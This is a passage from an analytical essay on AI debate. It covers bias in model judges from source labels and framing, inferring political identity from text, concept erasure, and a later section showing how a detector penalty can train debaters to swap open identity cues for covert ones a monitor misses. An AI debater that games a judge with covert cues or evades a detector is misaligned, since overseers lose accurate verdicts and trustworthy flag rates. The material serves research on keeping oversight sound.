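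Loi tested the idea with political labels in a preregistered study. He paired six fixed policy arguments with organisations and politicians from the United States, Germany and Switzerland, and collected 2,976 ratings of the arguments' strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about American AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an antiwar group, and College Republicans.

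| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

If the model just preferred Republicans, their name should have helped both arguments equally. To check this, Loi subtracted one gap from the other, much as in the formula for *D*:

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301

The model marked the national security argument down heavily when an antiwar group made it, but the label hardly affected the civil rights argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol also showed interactions larger than 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator Jev stayed below that level on every pair.

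Loi cautions that the study can't distinguish a penalty for one group from a bonus for the other, because it had no condition without a source. Another possible explanation is that CODEPINK seems less expert on national security. In an earlier exploratory audit by Loi, a mismatch between source and argument raised a rating. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public borrowing 0.75 instead of 0.65 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for opposing such changes. The model's stated reason was that he must have had good grounds to change his mind.

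A partisan judge, as in the earlier examples, rewards a debater for sounding like the judge's own group, but a model judge that looks for consistency might reward it for sounding like the people who usually hold the position it has to defend. A debater arguing for a higher inheritance tax would then do best to sound progressive, even if the designers had told the judge to act as a conservative. The neutrality rule would forbid both kinds of signaling, but a test that looked only for appeals to the judge's own group would miss the second.

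This prediction goes beyond the evidence. In Loi's experiments, the judge learned the source from a label that sometimes didn't match the text. Without a label, the judge has to guess the source from the text, so the guessed source will usually match the text.

### Changes of wording and model judges

Experiments that change only the wording for model judges are recent and mostly concern personal conflicts rather than party politics. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers kept the conflict the same and changed how the story was told, through small edits, a shift in point of view or brief attempts at persuasion. They also varied how they asked for the verdict, which alone often determined whether the models blamed the narrator. A debate judge's instructions could therefore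 influence its verdicts as much as a debater's choice of words.

Point of view can strongly affect a model's judgment. In one test in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model reads the same conflict as told by each person involved. Before any extra training, the model sided with the narrator in 45.3% of cases. This is an effect of presentation with no group involved, and it resembles choosing whether to tell the apartment story through the electrician or through a neighbour who opposes the building.

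The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to argue about moral questions, with rewards that the model gave itself. It became more decisive but not more independent. It still sided with the narrator in 44.0% of cases, and it accepted a user's framing of the problem in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%. When a larger model that took no part in the training scored the same answers, the rise was 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0). Training a judge to give firm verdicts might therefore make it easier to sway by framing.

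The evidence on moral vocabulary is correlational. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models working alone or in groups of two or three considered whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone for the greater good. A classifier scored how much each argument focused on harm. More talk of harm went with lower ratings of acceptability, with correlations of −0.19 for single models and −0.16 for pairs and groups of three, so harm framing accounts for only 2.6% to 3.6% of the variation in the ratings. The concreteness of the wording had almost no relationship to the ratings. Even the small figure for harm framing may overstate its influence, because a model that already opposes the sacrifice has reason to write about harm.

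It is hard to change wording without changing meaning. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if readers could reasonably understand two paraphrases differently, different verdicts don't prove that a judge made a mistake. Rewrites that preserve every fact can also add new material. One strategy in *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), which tests how rewritten voting webpages affect AI answers about elections, keeps the original content but adds opposing arguments and rebuts them. A judge who preferred the new page might be responding to a better argument.

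None of these experiments tests two politically coded versions of an argument on model judges with different political leanings, so none measures *D*. They show that presentation can change a model's verdict, but we don't yet know whether conservative-sounding presentation is especially persuasive to conservative-leaning judges.

### Debates before judges who already hold a view

Two studies put judges with known beliefs in front of real debates. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where they gave the lone advisor a side at random. GPT-4o played the debaters and the advisor. The judges recorded a verdict on each COVID-19 claim before and after, which gives the following shares of correct answers:

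| Judges | Debate | Single advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

After the session, mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with an advisor. For sceptical judges, the advantage was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). Both groups improved by about 7 points in debate, so the difference between them comes from the advisor, who misled mainstream judges and helped sceptical ones.

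This is encouraging for debate, because judges from two opposed camps learned roughly as much as each other from the same kind of argument. But the debaters didn't know which camp a judge came from, so they couldn't tailor their speeches to it. They also had documents to cite, and they rarely tried to build rapport, tell stories or appeal to empathy. Their most common strategy was to present conflicting evidence. Prompted debaters with good sources may have little use for identity cues, but training could lead them to use such cues if doing so won votes.

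Rahman and colleagues came closer to testing this with model judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, political stance and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and asked it to judge as that person. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters could see this description and 77.3% of the time when they couldn't, so seeing it made almost no difference to accuracy.

The description of the judge might still have changed the speeches. Both debaters saw it, so if both adapted to the judge, the effects could have cancelled out. To detect a reward for adapting, the researchers would have had to show the description to only one debater.

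The second study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used obscure scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. One had to keep its arguments consistent with the true general belief and the other with the false one, so every judge heard one debater who shared her belief and one who didn't.

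Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = 0.028) but did not improve with a single advisor. Judges were evidently willing to vote against the debater who shared their outlook when the other debater made a better case.

Some of the model judges did the opposite. When Claude Sonnet 4's instructions assigned it a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debater who agreed with the assigned belief therefore won more than 90% of the debates whether the belief was true or false. GPT-5.2's accuracy with a false belief also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

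A judge like Claude Sonnet 4 heavily rewards agreement, which hurts accuracy but is little evidence that it rewards covert cues. The debaters couldn't choose their positions, and when one side wins over 90% of the time regardless of style, style can change few verdicts. The instructions may also have exaggerated the preference for agreement, because the judge was supposed both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it heard good reasons. Designers who use such judges in place of partisan people should expect the judges to be more stubborn than those people.

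Both studies measured beliefs about facts, and neither varied how a debater sounded while keeping its position fixed. Scepticism about vaccines may be associated with a recognisable political group, but never having heard of supersonic aircraft isn't. The results make it less likely that human judges simply vote for whoever shares their starting point, but they don't show how people would vote on a question of value such as zoning.

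### How small an edge training can use

The evidence so far suggests that any effect of covert cues on verdicts is modest, but training can build on modest effects. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made two open-weight Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. For commercial models, the gain was 0.63 points.

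The replies chosen for the Llama models contained 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. That rate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply here, but the reward model probably also selected for something other than the number of facts, perhaps clarity, warmth or a style that suited the listener.

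But selection doesn't always work. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, the gain was only 0.26 points and not statistically significant. El and Zou's models gained votes from a similar method, but they learned from direct comparisons between two speeches for the same candidate. A conversation can succeed because the listener was easy to persuade, in which case imitating it teaches the model nothing useful.

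To see what a small edge means for debate, we can return to the simple rule that multiplies the odds of using a cue by the ratio of the two win rates in each round. If the debater wins 50% of the time without the cue and 50% plus δ with it, the number of rounds needed to go from even odds to ten to one is

*n* = ln 10 / ln(1 + 2δ)

Chance adds noise to this process. With *k* debates for each wording and one vote per debate, the standard error of the difference in win rates is about √(0.5/*k*). The edge is twice this error when *k* = 2/δ². The last column of the table gives this value of *k*, a rough guide to how many debates are needed to distinguish the edge from chance.

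| Edge from the cue | Rounds to reach ten to one | Debates needed with each wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 24 | 800 |
| 2 points | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1 point | 116 | 20,000 |
| 0.4 points | 289 | 125,000 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report their results in points of opinion. To convert these into votes, we assume that judges' final opinions follow a bell curve centred on a tie, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Moving everyone by 0.43 points, the average gain from personalisation, would then change about 0.7% of the votes. By the same formulas, a cue with that edge would need about 170 rounds and 42,000 debates with each wording. Asking for facts and evidence, which gained 2.29 points, would change about 3.7% of the votes. Training would therefore reinforce factual arguments much faster, and it would reinforce moral vocabulary only if that vocabulary didn't replace facts.

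The edge also has to be consistent from one debate to the next. If a conservative cue gains 2 percentage points with conservative judges and loses 2 with progressive ones, and 60% of the judges are conservative, the average edge is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.4 points. That edge would take 125,000 debates with each wording to stand out. If the debater can tell which kind of judge it has and chooses its cue to match, the edge is the full 2 points and would take only 5,000 debates with each wording.

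## Whether group identity can be removed from an argument without changing it

Because training can build on small effects, designers would like to remove identity cues from a speech before the judge reads it. They can do this if group identity is like an accent, which a debater could drop and still give the same reasons, but not if the reasons themselves reveal the group.

### How much ordinary speech reveals

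Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured how easily a listener could tell Republicans from Democrats in the US Congress. They took speeches from 1873 to 2016, dropped procedural phrases and very common words, and counted pairs of neighbouring words. This left 508,352 different phrases, which 7,732 speakers used 287 million times.

Their measure imagines a listener who thinks both parties equally likely and then hears a single phrase. If phrase *j* makes up a share *R*(*j*) of what Republicans say and a share *D*(*j*) of what Democrats say, the listener now believes that the speaker is a Republican with probability

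ρ(*j*) = *R*(*j*) / [*R*(*j*) + *D*(*j*)]

In 2007–2008, for example, "tax increase" made up about 87 of every 100,000 Republican phrases and 20 of every 100,000 Democratic ones, so a listener who heard it would be 81% sure of a Republican. Partisanship is the average probability that the listener gives to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σ *R*(*j*)ρ(*j*) + ½ Σ *D*(*j*)[1 − ρ(*j*)]

It equals 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

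Most of the half a million phrases are rare. A phrase that occurs only once in a session comes from one party, so a simple count treats it as perfect evidence of party. When Gentzkow and colleagues assigned speakers to parties at random, which makes the true value 0.5, the simple estimate was still far higher.

They corrected the error in two ways. One method measures how partisan a speaker's phrases are using only other people's speeches, so a phrase that only one person uses can't count as a sign of party. The other, which they preferred, fits a statistical model that penalises party differences, shrinking small ones to zero. It also adjusts for characteristics such as the speaker's state and gender. When they assigned parties at random, both methods gave values close to 0.5.

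After the correction, a listener who heard one minute of speech, or about 33 of the counted phrases, would on average give the speaker's true party a probability of 54% in 1873–1875, 57% in 1989–1990 and 73% in 2007–2009. A listener who always guessed the more likely party would be right somewhat more often than that. Without the correction, speech would appear no more partisan today than in the past.

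Most of the recent rise came from how the parties talk about a topic rather than which topics they raise, which matters for debate because the topic is fixed. But members of Congress also disagree about policy, and a Republican who mentions a tax increase is usually opposing one. When the designers assign the sides, a debater's position no longer shows what it believes, so 73% is probably too high for a debate speech of the same length.

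Language models can make similar guesses about ordinary people. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave two models 22,265 arguments from Debate.org, a website for written debates, and asked whether each author was a Republican or a Democrat. On single arguments, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.647 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had 0.619, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. When GPT-4o reported the highest confidence, it scored above 0.8.

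The models could also make these guesses from arguments that weren't about politics. When the researchers combined GPT-4o's most confident guesses about each person, it scored 0.742 from arguments about religion and 0.698 from arguments about science, compared with 0.750 from politics. On Reddit, combining guesses raised its score on non-political comments from 0.606 to 0.799. The models still did well after the researchers used classifiers to remove texts with explicit political content. Removing whole texts is a different test from deleting party names in a political speech, but the results suggest that the models have plenty of other clues.

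Both parties used some of the most informative words about equally, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage". The models apparently inferred the party from what people said about these topics, so deleting the words that one party uses more would miss part of the signal. But as in Congress, people on debate websites usually choose their own side, which makes their party easier to guess than an AI debater's apparent group. Lee and colleagues also studied only people who had stated their party or were active in a partisan forum.

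### What a count of moral words misses

To control moral vocabulary, designers first have to measure it. A common tool is a word list that sorts words by the five concerns of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty. A program counts the words in each category and calculates

*s*(*f*) = *n*(*f*) / *N*

where *n*(*f*) is the number of words in category *f* and *N* is the total for all five categories. Because the score is a share, a text with one care word and no other moral words gets the maximum score for care.

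Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, applied such a list to 134,136 texts in which language models attacked press releases from ten US agencies, most of them concerned with defence or intelligence. Each text used one of 23 persuasion techniques. One technique was flag waving, which appeals to pride in one's country or group, so we would expect it to score highest on loyalty. But it scored highest on care for all three models:

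| Model | Care | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Kao and colleagues suggest that patriotic appeals create a shared sense of concern. A simpler explanation is that a text about defending the nation contains many words for protection, which belong to the care category. The list counts these words the same way whether the thing being protected is a sick child or the country's honour.

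The moral appeal of an example is even harder to measure by counting words. "A nursing aide takes two buses to a district where she cannot afford to rent" contains no obvious moral word, and neither does "A retired electrician wants to replace his house with four flats". Both sentences might score zero, although the first appeals to the judge's concern for someone in difficulty and the second to her respect for an owner's plans. Kao and colleagues counted only words for virtues, so their method would also miss "harm" and "exclusion". None of the five categories is liberty, the value that matters most in the owner's case.

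A classifier that reads whole sentences, like the one Alshomary and colleagues added to Project Debater, could do better. But it would have to predict which value a reader will see in a story, and readers may disagree.

### Attempts to erase an attribute

Computer scientists have tried to remove information about an author's group from text while keeping the text useful. They usually work on the text's representation, the list of numbers that a model first converts the text into.

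Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network on tweets to do a simple task, such as predicting whether the tweet mentioned another user. At the same time, a second network, the adversary, tried to guess the author's race, gender or age from the representation. The first network learned to minimise

*L* = *L*(task) − λ*L*(adversary)

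where each *L* on the right is a measure of error and λ sets how much the adversary's failure counts. The network therefore did best when it succeeded at the task and the adversary failed.

By the end of training, the adversary was right only about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The attribute seemed to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a fresh classifier of the same design on the finished representations, and it recovered part of what the adversary had missed:

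| Task | Attribute | Classifier's accuracy without removal | Fresh classifier's accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

On tweets not used in training, the fresh classifier's accuracy on race in the sentiment task was even higher, at 59.7%. The researchers also tried larger adversaries, a higher λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries together reduced the classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 63.8%, compared with 67.4% without removal. No method worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

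The race labels came partly from the words in the tweets, so this dataset was unusually revealing. But the experiment was also easier than debate in one way, because sentiment and mentions have no inherent connection to race, gender or age, while a policy argument is connected to politics. Designers should test a filter with a classifier that had no role in building it.

Later methods, known as concept erasure, replaced the contest between networks with a calculation. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for one kind of removal. With two groups and known labels, it comes down to

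*x*′ = *x* − (μ₁ − μ₀)(*z* − *p*)

where *x* is the representation of a text, *z* is 1 for texts from one group and 0 for texts from the other, *p* is the share of texts with *z* = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two groups' average representations. The formula moves the groups towards each other until their averages coincide. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted features, then learns nothing about the group from ordinary training.

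Two groups can have the same average on a feature and still differ. Suppose a feature measures how much a speech stresses property, and progressive speeches always score 5, while half of conservative speeches score 0 and the other half score 10. Both groups average 5, but every speech that scores 5 is progressive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that a non-linear classifier can still detect a concept after linear erasure.

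*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure across a whole collection of texts from erasure within each category of a task. Debate needs the second kind because the judge knows which question is being debated. For example, conservatives might appeal to liberty more than progressives do on zoning and less on drug laws. The difference could cancel out over all debates, but a judge could still use it to infer a debater's group on either question.

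Newer methods also protect against non-linear classifiers. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) showed that earlier non-linear methods still leaked information about the attribute. They then removed the attribute gradually and recorded how much useful information was lost along the way. Less was lost with representations from more capable language models, which keep different kinds of information better separated. This suggests that more capable models may make it easier to remove identity from an argument while preserving the rest.

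However, even the best method can't always erase a group label and keep everything else. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that this is possible under ideal conditions, but the proof assumes that everything else is statistically independent of the group. If it isn't, part of what we want to keep also reveals the group, so no method can keep all of it and erase the group completely. When the researchers simulated a slight dependence, the damage was also slight.

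Whether identity can be separated from an argument depends largely on whether conservatives and progressives give different reasons for the same policy. They often do when the policy concerns apartments.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* puts a number on the smallest possible loss. If *X* is the original representation, *A* the group and *Z* an erased version that contains no information about *A*, then

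*I*(*Z*; *X*) ≤ *H*(*X* | *A*) = *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*; *A*)

The left side is how much of the original *Z* preserves, *H*(*X*) is all the information in the original, and *I*(*X*; *A*) is the information the original gives about the group. Even the best erasure must lose *I*(*X*; *A*), which is at most one bit when there are only two groups. That bit could be the difference between "because owners have a right to build" and "because families need homes". The formula doesn't measure how important the lost information is, and real methods may lose more than this minimum.

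All these methods change numbers inside a model, so they would help a human judge only if designers used them on the model that writes the speeches. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) tried something similar by removing a partisan component from a language model's internal activity. The model then completed "Raising the minimum wage should be..." in a balanced way, but its text on repealing Obamacare and on adding judges to the Supreme Court still leaned left. According to the paper, the method weakens partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality.

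### Four filters on the apartment debate

Filters that work on the text itself have the same problem. The table illustrates this by applying four filters in turn to two invented speeches for allowing apartments, one that sounds conservative and one that sounds progressive.

| Filter | First speech | Second speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | As conservatives, we say the city must end this overreach. A retired electrician has earned the right to build four flats on his own land. | As progressives, we say the city must end this exclusion. A nursing aide deserves a flat near the hospital where she works. |
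| Delete group names | The city must end this overreach. A retired electrician has earned the right to build four flats on his own land. | The city must end this exclusion. A nursing aide deserves a flat near the hospital where she works. |
| Replace loaded terms | The city must end this restriction. A retired electrician wants to build four flats on his own land. | The city must end this restriction. A nursing aide wants a flat near the hospital where she works. |
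| Balance moral vocabulary | Liberty and fairness require the city to end this restriction. A retired electrician wants to build four flats on his own land. | Liberty and fairness require the city to end this restriction. A nursing aide wants a flat near the hospital where she works. |
| Prescribe the example | Liberty and fairness require the city to end this restriction. On a typical plot, four flats could replace one house. | Liberty and fairness require the city to end this restriction. On a typical plot, four flats could replace one house. |

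Deleting group names removes very little of the signal. A judge can still infer the group behind each speech from the words "overreach" and "exclusion" and from the people in the stories. The deletion removes no arguments from these speeches, but it would from others. If the filter covers social groups as well as parties, a debater couldn't say that some American cities used zoning to keep Black families out of white neighbourhoods, which is relevant to where zoning rules came from.

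After the filter replaces the loaded terms, the judge has only the stories to consider. A debater who called the ban "overreach" was claiming that the city had exceeded its proper authority, and one who called it "exclusion" was claiming that the city was keeping people out. The word "restriction" conveys neither claim, so the judge no longer hears what is supposed to be wrong with the ban. Replacing "has earned the right" with "wants" similarly turns a moral claim into a statement about someone's wishes.

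Neutral replacements aren't always available. Gentzkow and colleagues give both "death tax" and "estate tax" as examples of well-known partisan phrases, although the second is the ordinary legal term. The party that uses a phrase more often can also change. Democrats used "American people" more often in 2007–2008, and Republicans did in 2015–2016, so designers would have to keep updating their list.

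The effectiveness of a list of banned terms is also hard to predict. To study part of the vocabulary, Gentzkow and colleagues assumed that removing some phrases leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. They call this assumption restrictive because some phrases are closer substitutes than others. A debater who can no longer write "overreach" may well write "red tape" instead.

Softer wording may not change how partisan readers react either. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), language models rewrote partisan news articles. Readers from the other side became more receptive when the rewrite addressed the article's ideological framing, but not when it only softened the language. The models' predictions of how well their rewrites would work were also too high, so designers shouldn't rely on a model's estimate of how well its own filter works.

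The third filter makes each speech mention liberty once and fairness once. Their moral vocabulary is now the same by word count, but the stories still point to different groups. This filter also adds content, because each debater has to invoke a value it hadn't chosen. If liberty is the better reason for the policy, equal mentions hide that from the judge. In a longer speech, a debater could satisfy the count and still argue only from ownership, for example by saying that fairness to owners requires the change.

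After the fourth filter, the speeches are identical and the judge can't tell which debater sounded conservative. But she has lost some evidence. The electrician's story showed that ordinary owners, not only developers, might build apartments. The aide's story showed that the ban can keep hospital staff away from their work. The designers now also choose the example, and their choice may be slanted too. Using a typical plot instead of a typical family on a waiting list makes the debate about land rather than housing.

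The filters look more effective here than they would be in practice, because each speech is only two sentences long. With 150 words, a debater would have to explain why liberty matters and what it requires, and that could make the group recognisable again. To prevent this, the format would have to prescribe the reasons as well, and the two sides would then have nothing to debate about values.

### How to word the rule

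One response is to accept that some identity content is a real reason and should stay. The rule would then ban only open cues and allow any reason or example that bears on the question. To apply it, a checker would ask whether a sentence supports the conclusion for a reader who doesn't know which group tends to say such things. The checker would keep "Owners should decide what to build on their land" and cut "As a lifelong conservative."

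A rule like this is fairly easy to enforce, and it doesn't penalise a side whose best reasons happen to be popular with one party. However, the electrician's story is relevant to the question, so a debater could use it even if training had rewarded it only because conservative judges like it.

Others would argue that a fixed format can separate evidence from affiliation well enough, even if some information about the group remains. The format might require each debater to state the effect it predicts, the evidence for it and the value at stake, using standard wording and a prescribed example. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* calls erasure "relaxed" when it leaves a little information about the group in order to keep more of the content. Simai and colleagues' simulation suggests that this can work when reasons and groups are only weakly connected.

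On this approach, the rule would set a limit on what a reader can infer:

*P*(correct guess | question, side) ≤ ½ + ε

The limit applies separately to each question and side, because on a subject like inheritance tax the side alone suggests a party. With two equally common groups and ε = 0.05, a reader who knows the question and the side could guess the debater's apparent group correctly at most 55% of the time. The designers would also have to decide whether the limit covers each speech or the whole debate, since a reader can combine hints from several speeches.

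The formula's result depends on who does the guessing. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five language models rated the partisanship of 10,000 news episodes. Their ratings showed the same main trends but differed on individual scores. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast gave more extreme ratings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave more moderate ones, and Llama 4 Scout's were slightly further to the left. A speech could therefore pass with one model and fail with another. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra found in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025) that naming the source of a text also changes how a model classifies it, so the reader shouldn't know which debater wrote the speech.

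Measuring slant directly has a similar problem, because the score depends on the sample texts. On the 1-to-5 scale in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a text scores 3 if it is balanced between a left-wing and a right-wing sample. Replacing the right-wing sample with a more extreme one moves the midpoint to the right, so the same text may now count as left-leaning. Designers can define the rule with such a scale, but they have to specify the reader and the sample texts, and update both as political language changes.

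The fixed format is more convincing for the factual part of the council's question. An estimate of how apartments would affect rents is equally good evidence whoever cites it, and a standard format would preserve most of it. But the council must also decide how much an owner's freedom should count against the neighbours' wishes, and there the reasons that reveal a group are also the reasons the judge has to weigh. A designer could use the fixed format for predicted effects and the narrow ban for arguments about values. Covert cues would then still be possible in the arguments about values, where no answer key could show that they had swayed the verdict.

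## What happens when debaters are trained against a detector

Designers who can't remove covert cues from arguments about values could use the detector penalty, which lowers a debater's reward for every flag. The penalty should discourage open cues because they are fairly easy to detect. Debaters might then argue neutrally, or they might shift to cues the detector misses (displacement).

### How a penalty can favour covert cues

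With a detector in the reward, a debater earns on average

E[*R*] = *P*(win) − λ*P*(flag)

where a win is worth 1 and a flag costs λ. The following numbers are invented to show how this works:

| Speech | Added chance of winning | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Open cue | 0.08 | 90% |
| Covert cue | 0.05 | 10% |
| Neutral text | 0 | 5% |

An open cue changes the debater's reward by 0.08 − 0.9λ, a covert cue by 0.05 − 0.1λ, and neutral text by −0.05λ. Open and covert cues do equally well when 0.03 = 0.8λ, or λ = 0.0375. Covert cues and neutral text do equally well when 0.05 = 0.05λ, or λ = 1. The open cue is therefore best when λ is below 0.0375, the covert cue when λ is between 0.0375 and 1, and neutral text when λ is above 1.

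| Cost of a flag (λ) | Open cue | Covert cue | Neutral text | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0 | Open cue |
| 0.1 | −0.010 | 0.040 | −0.005 | Covert cue |
| 0.5 | −0.370 | 0 | −0.025 | Covert cue |
| 1.5 | −1.270 | −0.100 | −0.075 | Neutral text |

A penalty above 1 hurts honest debaters too. The detector wrongly flags 5% of neutral speeches, so a neutral debater would lose more than 0.05 per debate, which is more than the covert cue was worth.

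Designers who tested the penalty only on open cues would miss this problem. Neutral text earns more than an open cue once λ exceeds 0.08/0.85, or about 0.094, so they might set λ to 0.1 and conclude that the rule works. At that setting, a covert cue still earns 0.045 more than neutral text. The penalty helps somewhat, because the cue now wins five extra debates in a hundred instead of eight, but the remaining cue is much harder to find.

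More generally, suppose that a cue raises the chance of winning by *g*, that the detector flags it with probability *q*, and that the detector flags neutral text with probability *f*. Neutral text is the better choice when

λ > *g*/(*q* − *f*)

If the detector flags a cue no more often than neutral text, no penalty will make the debater stop using it. The debater tries many cues during training, so a detector that catches most of them can still fail if it misses one that wins votes.

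### Why flags can fall while the cues remain

In the example, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 would cut the flag rate from 90% to 10%, although every speech would still contain a cue. Designers who knew the detector's error rates might try to correct for them by estimating the share of speeches with a cue as

(*F* − *f*)/(*q* − *f*)

where *F* is the overall flag rate. If they had measured *q* on open cues, they would calculate (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) and conclude that about 6% of speeches contained a cue. The correct value of *q* for the covert cue is 0.10, which gives 100%.

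A falling flag rate doesn't show that debaters are following the identity-neutrality rule. Win rates might not reveal violations either if both debaters use covert group cues.

Something like displacement may have happened in American politics. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) counted racial dog whistles in speeches to Congress between 1920 and 2020. A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a coded one for a particular group. The share of speeches containing dog whistles began to rise after 1954, when the Supreme Court ordered the integration of public schools. This fits historians' accounts of politicians turning to coded appeals as open racism became unacceptable. But the count includes ordinary uses of the same expressions, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise came from coded appeals.

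### How well detectors recognise coded language

Research on dog whistles is the closest available evidence on whether a detector could catch covert cues. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, some of which only signal who the speaker is. For example, "wonder-working power" tells listeners who know the phrase that the speaker is an evangelical Christian. Such a phrase is very close to a covert cue in a debate, but most of the glossary is about prejudice against minorities.

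The researchers asked GPT-3, an early large language model, what the expressions secretly meant. It gave the coded meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt neither defined dog whistles nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3% when the prompt did both. Across all prompts, it did much better on expressions from mainstream politics (56.0%) than on internet slang (29.4%).

Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores how toxic a text is. They put ordinary group names, slurs and dog whistles into the same hateful sentences. The versions with dog whistles scored as less toxic than those with ordinary group names. A debater penalised by such a tool could keep its message and lower its penalty by replacing the group's name with a dog whistle.

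A word list would cause the opposite problem in the apartment debate. The glossary includes "property rights" as a racial dog whistle, so a detector that searched for its terms would flag a debater for making a relevant argument about ownership. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most of their terms also have harmless meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones.

A language model can use the context to tell these meanings apart. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested this on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Some of the others used the same terms innocently. They gave the models a few examples first and compared them with 62 crowdworkers:

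| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a dog whistle is present | 66.8% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Identify it | 49.0% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

The models were more accurate than the crowdworkers on every task. This is encouraging because a detector that notices more than a typical judge could catch many cues before they affect a vote. But the study didn't test members of the groups that use the dog whistles, who are the people a cue has to reach.

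Kruk and colleagues then had GPT-4 sort about 100,000 passages from Reddit and Congress that contained known terms. They kept the passages it classified as coded three times in a row, which gave them 16,550 examples of 298 dog whistles. When they checked 400 by hand, 85.3% were correct. Most of the clear mistakes were passages that referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, as when a congresswoman objected to Muslims being treated as terrorists. A detector with this weakness could also penalise a debater for exposing an opponent's cue.

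### New codes are harder to find

These tests used terms that researchers already knew, but a debater trained against a detector would be rewarded for finding new ones. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, gave several systems a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and asked them to find the rest. They scored each system with

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25*PR*/(0.25*P* + *R*)

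where *P* is the share of its suggestions that were dog whistles and *R* is the share of the remaining dog whistles that it found. The formula gives more weight to *P*, to limit the number of false suggestions that people have to check.

Older methods, which look for words used in similar contexts, never scored above 6 out of 100. The researchers' system searches for posts similar to those with known dog whistles, then extracts suspicious terms. It scored 23.3 on a collection in which every post contained a dog whistle, but only 5.7 on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 4.6 on posts from Twitter.

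On Twitter, the system's best-scoring version found 1.5% of the missing terms, and 10% of its suggestions were correct. Another version found 60% of the missing terms, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct. The researchers used small open models, so newer ones may do better. They also counted a real term as an error if the glossary didn't include it. Still, the system tended to miss recent terms and terms that depend on context, the two kinds that a debater under a penalty would have most reason to use.

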